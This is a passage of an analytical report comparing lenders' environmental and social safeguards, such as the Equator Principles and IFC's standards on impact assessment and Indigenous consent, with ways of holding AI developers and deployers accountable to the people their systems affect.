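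Projects near protected areas paid higher loan margins when some of the arranging banks had a policy on ecosystems or species. When none did, proximity made no detectable difference. Within 200 metres of a protected area, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of arranging banks with such a policy was associated with a margin about 6.6 percent higher. At the sample's median margin of about 1.7 percentage points, that is roughly $115,000 a year on a $100 million loan. The effect disappeared beyond 1.5 kilometres, although damage from mines and roads can reach much further. Banks with deforestation policies also charged more where forest had already been lost, but they only weakly anticipated losses after the loan.

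Cojoianu and colleagues also found that banks charged a larger premium for projects near protected areas after governments agreed a global biodiversity framework in December 2022, including where more of the arranging banks were Equator signatories. They call this result tentative, and it is fragile. For projects inside protected areas, it implies that each ten-point rise in the share of Equator banks added about 45 percent to the margin, which seems too large to take at face value. Only 158 of the pairs lie inside protected areas, and about 8 percent of all the loans came after the agreement, so the estimate may rest on about a dozen loans.

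A developer can pay a higher margin and still build the project as planned, and Cojoianu and colleagues conclude that the pricing is not a strong incentive against serious harm. Their data covered only projects that got loans, so they could not tell whether careful banks had turned down the worst ones. They cite a 2017 study by Eshet, which found that Equator banks had not financed fewer hazardous projects than other banks. They also cite a 2025 study by Power and Tandja-M., which found that borrowers from Equator banks pay lower margins on average. The lower margins give companies some reason to accept the standards, but the cheaper loans might also go to companies that were already careful.

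Borrowers can also turn to other lenders. Only 17 of 65 infrastructure financiers in China's Belt and Road Initiative require borrowers to mitigate harm to biodiversity, according to research the paper cites. An earlier study led by Cojoianu found that banks in countries with strong commitments to divest from fossil fuels increased their lending to oil and gas companies abroad.

The best evidence that credit conditions can work comes from the Brazilian Amazon. From 2008, farmers there had to show they complied with environmental rules to get rural credit, and Assunção and colleagues (2020) found that this reduced deforestation. The state imposed the condition, and it applied whichever bank a farmer used. This suggests that lenders' standards are effective when borrowers have no easy alternative, which a voluntary group of banks cannot ensure by itself.

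### The Dakota Access pipeline

The Dakota Access pipeline carries oil about 1,900 kilometres from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under the Missouri River less than a kilometre upstream of the reservation of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which depends on the river for water. In July 2016 the US Army Corps of Engineers approved the crossing based on a short environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement. The Tribe sued, and thousands of people joined protest camps near the route.

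Seventeen banks agreed that summer to lend the project $2.5 billion. Citigroup, Mizuho, TD and the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ led the group. All four were Equator signatories, as were most of the others, including Wells Fargo, ING, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and the Norwegian bank DNB.

Under the 2013 version of the Principles, a project in a Designated Country such as the United States met the requirements on assessment, consultation and complaints by complying with national law. The banks therefore did not have to apply the Performance Standards, including the standard on Indigenous consent. They could treat the Corps's approval as evidence that the project complied, even though the Tribe was challenging its legality in court. In March 2020 a federal judge agreed with the Tribe that the Corps should have prepared the full statement. By then oil had been flowing for almost three years.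 An appeals court later upheld the ruling but let the pipeline keep operating.

The lenders did have leverage during construction, because the company could draw only $1.1 billion until it had the remaining federal permission for the river crossing. But this condition did not require the Tribe's agreement. The Obama administration withheld the permission in December 2016, the Trump administration granted it two months later, and the rest of the money became available.

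ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan in the spring of 2017, when the pipeline was nearly finished. The sales distanced the banks from the project but took no money from it, because the buyers took over the loan. Campaigners also pressured the lenders' customers. Seattle's city council voted to stop using Wells Fargo, partly because of the pipeline, but the city renewed its contract with the bank in 2018 after no other bank bid for the work.

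The case helped push the signatories to revise the Principles. The Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles Draft for Consultation* (June 2019) contained two options on Indigenous consent. One expected clients everywhere, including in Designated Countries, to consult affected peoples "with the goal of achieving" their consent. The final text, in force since 2020, requires the independent check against PS7 that Wonder Valley could face, both in Designated Countries and elsewhere. In Designated Countries, banks must also consider a project's specific risks and decide whether any of the Performance Standards could serve as guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned that the changes could significantly affect American projects, particularly if companies left the new obligations until late in the financing.

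Under the 2020 rules, the banks would probably have had to hear from a consultant about Standing Rock before lending. The company might have argued that the crossing lay outside the reservation and did not affect land or resources under customary use, but this would have been hard to defend because the Tribe relied on the river. As at Wonder Valley, the banks could still have lent without clear consent by accepting its absence as a "justified deviation" from the standard.

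### Who else could withhold something

Governments can refuse to buy AI from a developer or from a company that resells its model. In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI systems that affect people's rights, consult affected communities about them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies were to stop using systems that did not meet the requirements. These requirements are close to what a lender asks of a dam builder. In 2025 the next administration replaced the memorandum with one that kept impact assessments and appeals but refers to consulting users and the public instead of affected communities. A buyer's conditions normally cover only its own use of a system, so a developer can accept them for one agency and sell the same model elsewhere without them.

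A regulator can withhold access to a whole market. Few countries require a licence to release a general-purpose model, but regulators can act after release. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It restored the service about a month later, after telling people more about how it used their data and giving them a way to object to training on it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it, and to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. This is probably the strongest leverage anyone outside the United States and China has over a developer's decision to release a model. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess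 and reduce large-scale risks, but does not require them to seek the consent of the people at risk.

The state that hosts a data centre can refuse land, water and a grid connection to the company that builds it. This gives the state power over the developer only if the developer can't run its models elsewhere. Host states also compete for investment, and Alberta exempted Wonder Valley from the assessment that a lender would have required. A small country that blocks a model risks losing a useful service while the developer loses few customers, so small countries would have more influence if they acted together.

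Insurers can refuse to cover a developer or deployer, or charge more unless it takes precautions. Many American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful. An insurer could have more influence by offering cover on the condition that the company assesses harms and answers complaints. But it would have little reason to care about harms for which nobody can sue, because it would not have to pay for them. For example, a translator who loses work to a model usually has no legal claim against its developer.

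Development banks lend to governments that use AI in public services. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework has no standard on AI, but it applies to everything the Bank supports through investment project financing, its usual kind of project loan. Loans that support a government's budget, or that pay out when a government programme achieves agreed results, follow separate rules instead.

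Suppose a ministry borrows $80 million through investment project financing to modernise its welfare system, and part of the money pays for a model that decides who receives cash transfers. The safeguards apply to that part too. The ministry must assess whether the system could discriminate against vulnerable people in access to benefits, consult the people affected and set up a way for them to complain. It may not do this well, because the Bank's specialists have more experience with land and pollution than with software, and a software component can look low-risk compared with a road.

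The World Bank can stop paying the ministry, and the ministry can refuse to pay the contractor that builds the system. A local contractor that depends on the contract would have good reason to comply. The frontier developer whose model the contractor uses may never have dealt with the Bank or the ministry, and would lose one small customer if the ministry cancelled the contract.

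## Identifying affected people and tracing harm to its source

A bank can require a dam builder to consult the people who live in the valley because a surveyor can find them. A bank or regulator with the same power over an AI developer would first have to work out whom the developer should consult. How hard that is depends on the people and the use of the model.

### How an impact assessment draws its boundary

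PS1 contains a wide boundary and a narrow one. The wide one, the area of influence, covers everywhere the dam is likely to affect, including through its transmission line and in combination with other dams. IFC also includes unplanned but predictable developments that a project causes, even if they happen later or elsewhere, such as a settlement that might grow up along the dam's access road.

*International Finance Corporation's Guidance Notes* (2012) draws the narrow boundary around affected communities, defined as people in the project's "near geographical proximity" who face direct harm, or a risk of it, to their physical environment, health or livelihoods. The company must offer consultation and a grievance mechanism only to these communities. Other members of the public can write to the company, which must register and assess what they send but need not reply. Proximity is not always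 decisive in practice. IFC's complaint office has taken up the case of people who borrowed from Cambodian microlenders and do not live near any particular site.

Suppose 300 households fish below the dam. The assessor first records conditions before construction, known as the baseline, and finds that each household catches about 200 kilograms of fish a year. The assessor then works out a causal pathway. The dam will cut fish off from their spawning grounds, fewer young fish will survive, and the catch will fall to about 110 kilograms. Even without the dam, overfishing would have reduced the catch to 180 kilograms, and IFC tells assessors of cumulative impacts to leave out whatever would happen without the project. The dam is therefore responsible for a loss of 70 kilograms per household, or 21,000 kilograms a year across all 300. Finally, the assessor maps the stretch of river where catches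 will drop and lists the households that fish there, noting which are vulnerable.

PS1 also requires the company to identify the communities that an emergency could affect and help them prepare. A dam company must therefore identify everyone in the path of a burst, even though a burst is unlikely.

To follow these steps, an assessor needs a baseline that stays stable long enough to measure, a pathway that someone can describe in advance, and a way to link the harm to particular people. None of this strictly requires a physical site, but IFC wrote much of PS1 for physical sites. The duties to map an area of influence and to identify affected communities and vulnerable people apply where a project has "specifically identified physical elements, aspects, and facilities". A data centre has these, but a model release probably does not.

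### Six groups of people

The deployment of frontier AI affects at least six groups, and one person can belong to several of them.

| Group | Can anyone name its members beforehand? | Is it bounded? | Can anyone trace the harm to one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose data or languages trained the model | Some, such as the authors of known books | Yes, once training ends, though a language may have millions of speakers | Sometimes, but several developers may use the same material |
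| Workers whose tasks the model takes over | Within one firm, yes; across an occupation, no | Loosely, by occupation | Rarely, because employers can choose among similar models |
| People subject to a deployer's decisions | Usually, from the deployer's files | Yes, apart from future applicants | Usually to the deployer, less often to the developer |
| Users harmed by the product | Account holders, yes; which of them will come to harm, no | Yes for a service with accounts; no for a model anyone can download | Often, from records of what the model produced |
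| Third parties harmed by misuse | No | No | Seldom, unless investigators find the attacker's records |
| Everyone exposed to a large-scale failure | There is no need, because it is everyone | Only by the reach of the failure | Perhaps, if a single system fails |

People subject to a deployer's decisions most resemble the people in the valley, because there is usually a list of them. People who label training data are also fairly easy to find, since a contractor pays them.

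A baseline is harder to establish for workers than for the dam, whose assessor could separate its effect from that of overfishing. Earlier translation software was already putting pressure on translators' pay before frontier models arrived, and the models have kept changing since. An economist might estimate how much of the fall in pay is due to AI, but the estimate would apply to the occupation as a whole and would not explain why a particular translator lost a client. An employer's list of dismissed staff would also omit the people it would have hired without AI, and nobody can identify them.

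*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 percent of the world's population has used generative AI tools. A developer with accounts and logs can reach its users more easily than a dam builder can reach a remote village, but it cannot tell in advance which users the product will hurt.

A developer may know that its product will harm people without knowing which people. If a product has ten million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, the developer can expect about 100 victims a year. It can assess and reduce the harm without identifying them. Consultation is harder, because the developer would have to approach all ten million users, who each face a small risk, and most of them may have little interest in replying.

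For misuse and large-scale failures, the nearest equivalent in project finance is a map of the area that would flood if a dam burst. A map of those at risk from an engineered pandemic would cover the whole world. A risk that widespread would justify a great deal of precaution, but the map would not help a developer decide whom to consult.

### Developer, deployer or user

A person with a complaint needs to know who is responsible, and several companies may stand between a model and the person it harms. Voluntary AI guidance from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts companies by their involvement in a harm. Under this guidance, a company that causes a harm should stop and put it right. One that contributes substantially should end its contribution, remedy its share, and use its influence over the others involved. A company linked to the harm only through a business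 partner should press that partner to act.

In one OECD example, a company designs software to monitor workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and sells it to an employer with a record of unlawful union-busting. The employer uses the results to dismiss suspected organisers. The developer has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do damage, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. In a variant, a university gets the same system for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The developer has not contributed substantially to that harm because it had no good reason to expect the secret monitoring.

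A developer's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee about a customer. A firm that sells to forty employers can look into each of them, but a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may have many more customers, some of whom build products for customers of their own. The OECD accepts that such a company may be linked to harm through thousands of business relationships, and advises it to start where harm would be most likely and most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how fully it can be undone.

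Under a foreseeability test, a developer could avoid responsibility by not asking what its customers do. The OECD partly guards against this by including misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable", whether or not the company foresaw it. Fraud and malware are now foreseeable uses of a capable model, so a developer that left out safeguards against them could hardly claim to be surprised, though the criminal would still bear most of the blame.

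Sometimes the evidence does not identify the model involved. The victim of a fraudulent email, for example, may be sure that a model wrote it but have no way to find out whose. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem with a drug whose effects appeared in the daughters of women who had taken it decades earlier. Many of the daughters could no longer identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Under the same rule, three AI developers with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 towards a loss of $1 million.

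The approach fits AI less well than it fitted the drug, which was essentially the same whoever made it. Models differ in their safeguards, and criminals presumably favour those with the weakest. If the developer with 20 percent of the market supplied 70 percent of the fraud, dividing liability by market share would make its more careful competitors pay for most of the damage. Dividing it by share of known misuse would be fairer, but someone would have to collect the data.

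### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the most natural version of this principle is circular. Suppose a ministry will use a new model either to check disability claims or to plan bus routes. The first choice affects claimants and the second affects passengers. Nobody can tell which group should take part until the ministry has decided, but its decision may depend on who takes part.

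Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This removes the circularity but, as he acknowledged, would give virtually everyone a say in virtually everything. That seems absurd for most local decisions, but less so for the release of a frontier model, which could plausibly affect most people alive. Even then, Goodin's solution gives a developer no practical way to choose whom to ask.

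Critics doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a say in it. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to the same woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but none of them is entitled to vote on it. The example works because the men have no claim to marry her. A job applicant has no claim to the job, but arguably has a claim not to be rejected because of a faulty filter. This suggests that the principle should cover people whose rights or basic interests are at stake, which is roughly how lenders apply it.

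David Miller raised a more practical objection in *Democracy's Domain* (2009). Each decision affects different people, so the principle would require a new electorate every time, but democracy works best among people who trust each other and expect to keep making decisions together. Some theorists would include only the people a decision binds. A welfare claimant would then have a say over the agency's model, but a translator who loses work to a model would not, because nobody has ordered the translator to do anything. That seems too narrow an account of what a developer owes people, even if it is right about who should vote.

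Lenders largely avoid the circularity by setting the options first. An assessment for a new dam has to examine feasible alternatives, including other locations. If the company is considering three valleys, the assessor can list the people in all three, although the company still decides which valleys to consider.

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the options in this way, because deployers will choose most of the uses after release. IFC has a rule for a somewhat similar case. A company that expects significant harm to local people but does not yet know where it will build must write down how it will identify and engage them once it knows. A developer could make a comparable commitment at release, for instance by requiring any customer that uses the model for hiring or welfare to identify and inform the people affected. This would be less reliable than IFC's rule, because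 IFC's client will eventually learn the location, while a deployer may never tell the developer how it uses the model. Someone who has downloaded an open model has no reason to report their use.

### How assessors shape the impacts they measure

The assessor also has to decide what to count. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which assessors define so that they can measure harms and hold someone accountable for them. What counts as an impact depends on who does the assessing, what methods they know, and who has the power to demand accountability. An assessment can therefore cover its chosen impacts thoroughly and still miss much of the harm people suffer.

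Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to decide on 40,000 claims and gets 2 percent of them wrong. An assessor who measures accuracy will report 98 percent whether the agency overpaid 700 people and cut off 100, or overpaid 100 and cut off 700, though these outcomes are very different for the claimants. Neither breakdown includes the weeks a claimant spent proving a disability to a system that had already rejected the claim.

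This does not make impacts arbitrary, since the people whom the agency wrongly cut off lost money by any measure, but it is a good reason to involve claimants before the assessor chooses the measures. IFC partly allows for this. A cumulative impact can qualify for assessment if either scientists or affected communities consider it important, although this helps only people whom the assessor has already placed inside the boundary.

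AI researchers have experimented with sharing the choice of criteria. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) worked with non-governmental organisations and a research council of several kinds of stakeholder to develop a method for auditing individual AI projects. The auditors interview a project's staff and rate the project against a published catalogue of criteria. Outsiders can therefore dispute the criteria, but the people a project affects did not necessarily choose them.

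### What AI impact assessments now require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of this kind. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them. The deployer must also say who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator.

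Article 27 falls short of PS1 in two respects. It does not require deployers to involve the affected groups, though the Act's preamble encourages them to. It also exempts most private employers, even though the Act classes AI for screening job applicants as high-risk.

The Article 27 duty does not apply yet either. Deployers were due to start complying in August 2026, but the EU postponed the duty by amending the Act in July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The first date covers Article 27 and a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* adds that the amendments give deployers more latitude over the assessments. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the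 implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support in place. In *AI Omnibus*, critics at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law expect providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules start.

In a June 2026 report on states' obligations, the UN human rights office recommended that states require human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life and include affected communities in them (CADE, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*). The assessments should cover cumulative harm and harm to groups as well as individuals. Assessing group harm matters for people who cannot show that a model injured them personally but belong to a group that it treats worse on average.

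The UN office also dealt with harm that nobody can trace in advance. According to García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a state's duty begins when it knows or ought to know of a risk, and it cannot plead ignorance of risks that researchers have already documented. If it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk in a sensitive field such as policing or welfare, it may have to not deploy the system. But García Salamanca observes that the report proposes no binding mechanism for states that ignore it. García Salamanca also describes "jurisdictional gaps", in which data collection, labelling and deployment take place in different countries and no single state oversees the whole system.

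The OECD's guidance defines stakeholders most broadly, as people or groups with rights or interests that an AI system could harm, however far away they live. It lists people whose data trained the system, data workers, people living near computing facilities, monitored employees and recipients of government services. The OECD asks companies to let stakeholders contribute before major decisions, but concedes that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be able to consult people about a specific product only in certain high-risk settings. Where a company cannot reach them, it may consult unions, civil society groups or independent experts instead. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomes the approach in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* but regrets that the text fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment.

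### When the deployment is narrow

Most of these difficulties come from thinking about a model in general. A particular deployment can be much more like a dam. The welfare agency has the names and addresses of its claimants. It knows when the system will start and can compare the model's decisions with those its caseworkers made the year before. If it wrongly stops a payment, the file shows who authorised the decision and on what grounds. The agency could write to every claimant, survey a sample or meet claimants' organisations without any new theory or technology.

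Züger and colleagues favour this scale for a related reason: they argue that nobody can calculate AI's net environmental effect worldwide, so assessors have to proceed case by case. The second condition therefore seems to hold about as well for people subject to a deployer's decisions as it does for the dam. It also holds for the agency's own caseworkers, whose jobs the model may change.

The agency's files still leave out people who never apply because they have heard that the system is unfair, and children whose parents lose a payment may appear only as a number. Even claimants who are in the files may not know that a model was involved. Fewer than one in five of the 135 countries and jurisdictions that Adams and colleagues studied require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. An agency could inform claimants by adding one sentence to each decision letter.

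Narrow assessments can also miss harm that builds up across deployments. Suppose five employers each use a different screening tool, and each tool wrongly rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has about a one in 400 chance (0.3^5) of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is three in ten. Each employer's own assessment would show a 30 percent error rate in both cases, even though all five employers would reject far more of the same qualified people in the second.

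Dam builders face the same problem when several of them want to use the same river. IFC advises that when many projects each contribute a little to the harm, a regional or sectoral assessment may work better than one by a single company, and that it will typically need the government's participation. An employment regulator could do this for hiring by finding out which models employers use and whether the same applicants are rejected everywhere. It would need employers to disclose their suppliers, and developers to disclose which products run on their models.

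## Free, prior and informed consent: its meaning and its record

Under the lenders' standards, most people harmed by a project can comment on it but cannot stop it. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim when their land or culture is at stake, because the standards call for their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Only certain groups have this right, for reasons that go beyond the harm they face, and companies have seldom shown that they obtained consent. Anyone who thinks that people should be able to refuse an AI system will probably look to FPIC as a model, and both facts limit its use for that purpose.

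### What the four words mean

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007, refers to free, prior and informed consent in six articles without defining it (United Nations, 2007). *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, explains what the term means.

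Consent is free when nobody coerces, manipulates or harasses the people deciding, and when they choose their own representatives and help design the process. It is prior when they decide before anyone else has approved the proposal, and early enough to change it. It is informed when they have accurate information, in a language they understand, about the project's size, pace and reversibility, the reasons for it, and the harms and benefits to expect. They may also need money for their own advisers. Consent means they can say yes or no, and the Expert Mechanism adds that they can propose a different project.

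The Declaration is strictest about relocation. Article 10 prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent and an agreement on fair compensation. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws that may affect them or approving projects on their land. A government can read this as a duty to seek consent, but many Indigenous advocates read it as a duty to obtain it, since there seems little point in asking if a refusal changes nothing. Article 10's stricter wording supports the governments' reading, at least for projects that relocate nobody. Even so, the Expert Mechanism insists that Indigenous peoples have a right to influence the outcome as well as to be heard.

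Unlike the Declaration, Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989, is a treaty, but only about two dozen countries have ratified it, and in some ways it requires less than the Declaration. Article 6 requires governments to consult in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Article 16 requires free and informed consent to relocation, but a government that cannot get it may still move people after following a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry, that gives them effective representation.

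IFC's *Performance Standard 7* (2012) requires the company to negotiate in good faith with the affected community, and to document both a process that the two sides accepted and evidence that they agreed. It does not define "free", "prior", "informed" and "consent" separately. Consent can exist even when individuals or groups within the community "explicitly disagree". For example, if a council of elders approves a dam under the community's usual rules and a fifth of the families object, the company may still have consent. *FPIC at the IFC* (Salcito, 2020), a study for the human rights group NomoGaia, objects that IFC looks for a written agreement without testing whether the process behind it was free, prior or informed.

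### When PS7 requires consent

PS7 requires consent in four circumstances:

- The project would harm land or natural resources that an Indigenous people traditionally owns or uses.
- It would move them off such land, where they hold it in common.
- It would do significant and unavoidable damage to cultural heritage that is essential to their identity.
- The company wants to make commercial use of their cultural heritage, including their knowledge.

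The last of these does not depend on a construction site, and could conceivably apply to a company that trains a model on traditional knowledge. For the other three, people do not need legal title, because customary use is enough, even if it is seasonal. PS7 is strictest about relocation. The company must first look for a design that moves nobody, and then may not proceed without consent.

The World Bank's *ESS7* (2018), the equivalent standard for governments that borrow from the Bank, requires consent in much the same circumstances, apart from commercial use. It also covers peoples who live in voluntary isolation. Asking for their consent would require the contact they have avoided, and could expose them to diseases to which they have no immunity. The Bank therefore stops processing any part of a project that would lead to unwanted contact. In at least this case, a lender treats being unable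 to ask people as a reason not to proceed.

### Consent, consultation and veto

People often use "consent" loosely for several weaker procedures. What separates them is what happens when a community objects.

| Procedure | What it requires | If most of the community objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company shares its plans, listens and responds | The company may proceed |
| Informed consultation and participation | The company also builds people's views into its decisions and reports how | The company may proceed |
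| Broad community support | IFC judges for itself whether the community largely supports the project | IFC should not find support, but the company has broken no duty of its own |
| FPIC under PS7 | The company and the people negotiate and document an agreement | The company has not met the standard |
| Veto | Somebody has the legal power to stop the project | The project stops |

IFC's 2006 standard required only free, prior and informed *consultation*, which is weaker than consent but has the same initials. MIGA's *Performance Standard 7* (2007), from the World Bank Group's political risk insurer, uses the same wording. IFC moved to consent in 2012.

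Whether FPIC amounts to a veto depends on whether the veto would apply to the financing or to the project itself. Under PS7, an Indigenous people has something close to a veto over IFC's money, since the borrower cannot meet the standard without an agreement. It cannot veto the project, because the company could borrow elsewhere and build with a licence from the state. Equator Principles guidance denies a veto to individuals and sub-groups but leaves open whether a whole people has one. Equator banks can accept the lack of clear consent as a justified deviation, as they could have done for the Dakota Access pipeline. Some governments expressly rule out a veto. Colombian law requires companies to consult Indigenous communities but, as Salcito points out, lets the state approve a project without their agreement.

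### Why only some people have this right

The Expert Mechanism grounds FPIC mainly in self-determination, a people's right to govern itself and control its land and resources. It also appeals to freedom from racial discrimination, because colonial states justified taking Indigenous land with doctrines that treated its owners as inferior. Many of those states had signed treaties with Indigenous nations, which made sense only if the nations could refuse to sign. A people holds the right collectively, so no individual member can exercise it.

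Being affected by a project therefore does not by itself give people a right to consent. Suppose the reservoir in the valley will flood two farms of the same size, one belonging to the Indigenous fishing people and the other to a family that arrived 20 years ago. Both may lose the same income and grieve equally for their homes, but only the fishing people have a right to consent, because the project would take part of a territory they have a claim to govern.

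IFC gives a somewhat different reason. PS7 requires consent because Indigenous peoples may be particularly vulnerable to losing land and resources. If vulnerability were the basis, landless labourers might have a similar claim, and a prosperous Indigenous nation might have none. The World Bank applies its standard whether or not a people is vulnerable, which fits self-determination better. The difference matters for any attempt to extend FPIC, because many people are vulnerable to decisions about AI, but few of them belong to a people whose territory those decisions would take.

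The Inter-American Court of Human Rights based a requirement of consent on land rights in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest. Suriname had allowed companies to log and mine there, and argued that the land belonged to the state. The Court held that the Saramaka own their territory in common, as a distinct people living by its own customs, and that this ownership would be meaningless if it did not include the resources they need to survive as a people.

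The state could still grant concessions if it consulted the Saramaka in accordance with their customs, gave them a reasonable share of the benefits and ensured an independent assessment beforehand. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, it also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. In the Court's reasoning, the Saramaka were entitled to a say because of their tie to the territory, and the severity of the harm determined how strong that say was. They qualified as a people with a territory of their own, although they had no claim to have been there first.

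In *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Court ruled that a state cannot leave consultation to a company with an interest in the outcome. In 1996 Ecuador had granted oil exploration rights over much of the Sarayaku people's land in the Amazon without consulting them. The oil company then tried to win them over with offers that included money and jobs, and they refused. Its crews still cut trails through the forest and planted about 1,400 kilograms of explosives for seismic surveys. The Court held that consultation must begin at the planning stage and aim in good faith at an agreement. It ordered Ecuador to deal with the explosives and pay about $1.3 million, but did not hold that the project had needed the Sarayaku's consent.

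Lenders make the company responsible for seeking consent, which is understandable because the company is their customer. But this means the party seeking consent is usually the one that will lose money if the answer is no.

### A refusal that held

The Dongria Kondh live in the Niyamgiri hills in the Indian state of Odisha and regard the hilltops as sacred. The mining group Vedanta had built an alumina refinery below the hills and wanted to supply it with bauxite mined from the top. India's environment ministry refused permission for the mine in 2010, and the state-owned company that was to run it with Vedanta challenged the refusal in court. In April 2013 the Supreme Court left it to the village assemblies to decide whether the mine would violate the villagers' religious and other rights under the Forest Rights Act of 2006.

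The state government selected 12 villages, which campaigners criticised as a small fraction of those with a stake in the hills. All 12 voted against the mine that summer. The ministry rejected the mine in January 2014, and two years later the Supreme Court refused to let the state company reopen the matter.

The villagers had several uncommon advantages. Their assemblies already existed and had powers under national law, so no new body was needed to speak for them. The court asked them a definite question about one mine on one hill, and the ministry, which had already opposed the mine, was willing to act on the answer. Lenders' standards played no part in the decision. But the refinery was built before anyone asked the villages about the mine, and Vedanta has since run it on bauxite from elsewhere.

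### What happened under PS7

IFC made 2,116 investments between 2012 and 2020 and applied PS7 to 29 of them. Salcito found that no more than four of the 29 led to a documented consent process that the communities accepted. Comparing the four with all 2,116 investments makes the record look worse than it was, because many of IFC's investments have nothing to do with Indigenous land. A fairer comparison is with the 19 projects whose published documents showed at least one of the circumstances that call for consent. The documents for the other ten did not establish whether any of those circumstances existed.

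The follow-up report, *"Missing Peoples" at IFC* (Salcito 2021), states that IFC publicly documented only one consent agreement among the 29 projects. This is consistent with the higher count, because in three other cases the national government published an agreement and IFC did not. The true number of times that people consented could be higher than either count, since the research treats a lack of public evidence as a lack of consent. IFC told Salcito that it holds records of consent that it will not release, so outsiders cannot check.

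The best-documented success is Upper Trishuli, a hydroelectric project in Nepal. A consultant worked with the national federation of Indigenous peoples to hold talks in ten communities, and planned the meetings around differences of gender, class and social standing. The talks covered the project's harms and benefits. At a ceremony led by lamas and shamans, the communities handed the company a signed statement of consent. Nepali law did not require any of this. IFC had originally expected to base consent on much less, namely compensation for a handful of families and some benefits for those who used the local forest.

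The same standard led to a very different result at Kabeli, another Nepali hydroelectric project. According to the project documents, consent was unnecessary because only one of the 13 households losing land was Indigenous, and it would lose 1.8 percent of its holdings. This reasoning overlooked four cultural sites that the dam would also affect. PS7 sets no minimum number of affected people for requiring consent, and a sacred place can matter to a community even if it is not on any household's land.

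### How consent fails

A company can avoid seeking consent by deciding that nobody entitled to give it lives in the project area. The PS7 criteria for recognising an Indigenous people are its identity, attachment to a territory, institutions and language, all in varying degrees, so applying them takes a good deal of judgement. In India, one IFC client cited families' individual land titles as a reason not to seek collective consent, while another dismissed families without titles as squatters. Consultants for a gas terminal in El Salvador noticed no Indigenous people on their visits and therefore concluded that the risks to them were minimal, but the terminal's power line crosses a municipality where most people speak Nahuat, an Indigenous language.

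In Brazil, several clients left out the *quilombolas*, whose ancestors, like the Saramaka's, escaped slavery. By the end of 2019, Brazil had recognised 2,770 quilombola communities but given only 93 of them title to their land. Salcito found no case in which IFC required consent for investments in a whole company or a portfolio rather than a particular site.

IFC has defended some of these decisions. At a farming project in Vietnam that displaced 21 minority households, it reasoned that three had lost household rather than communal land, and that the other 18 had settled there too recently to claim traditional use. This was not clearly wrong, but PS7 can also cover people who lost their ancestral territory within their own lifetimes, as the 18 households apparently had.

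IFC says it rarely invests in projects that affect Indigenous peoples. Salcito tested this claim by screening 1,010 of IFC's riskier investments and found 502 at rural or undeveloped sites where public information did not rule out an Indigenous presence. In at least 125, there was evidence that Indigenous people could be at risk. The screening was mostly desk research, and site visits would probably eliminate some of the 125. But if even a third of those outside the 29 were confirmed, IFC should have applied PS7 about twice as often as it did.

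Companies also ask at the wrong time. In three oil and gas exploration projects, IFC judged that its investment came too early to require consent. In India and Malaysia, among other places, it came too late, because a government or company had already taken or degraded the land. Each argument can sound reasonable on its own, but together they may leave no time when a people can refuse. Salcito observes that some countries require a company to exploit whatever its exploration finds. In those countries, a community asked only after exploration will be asked about oil the company is already obliged to extract.

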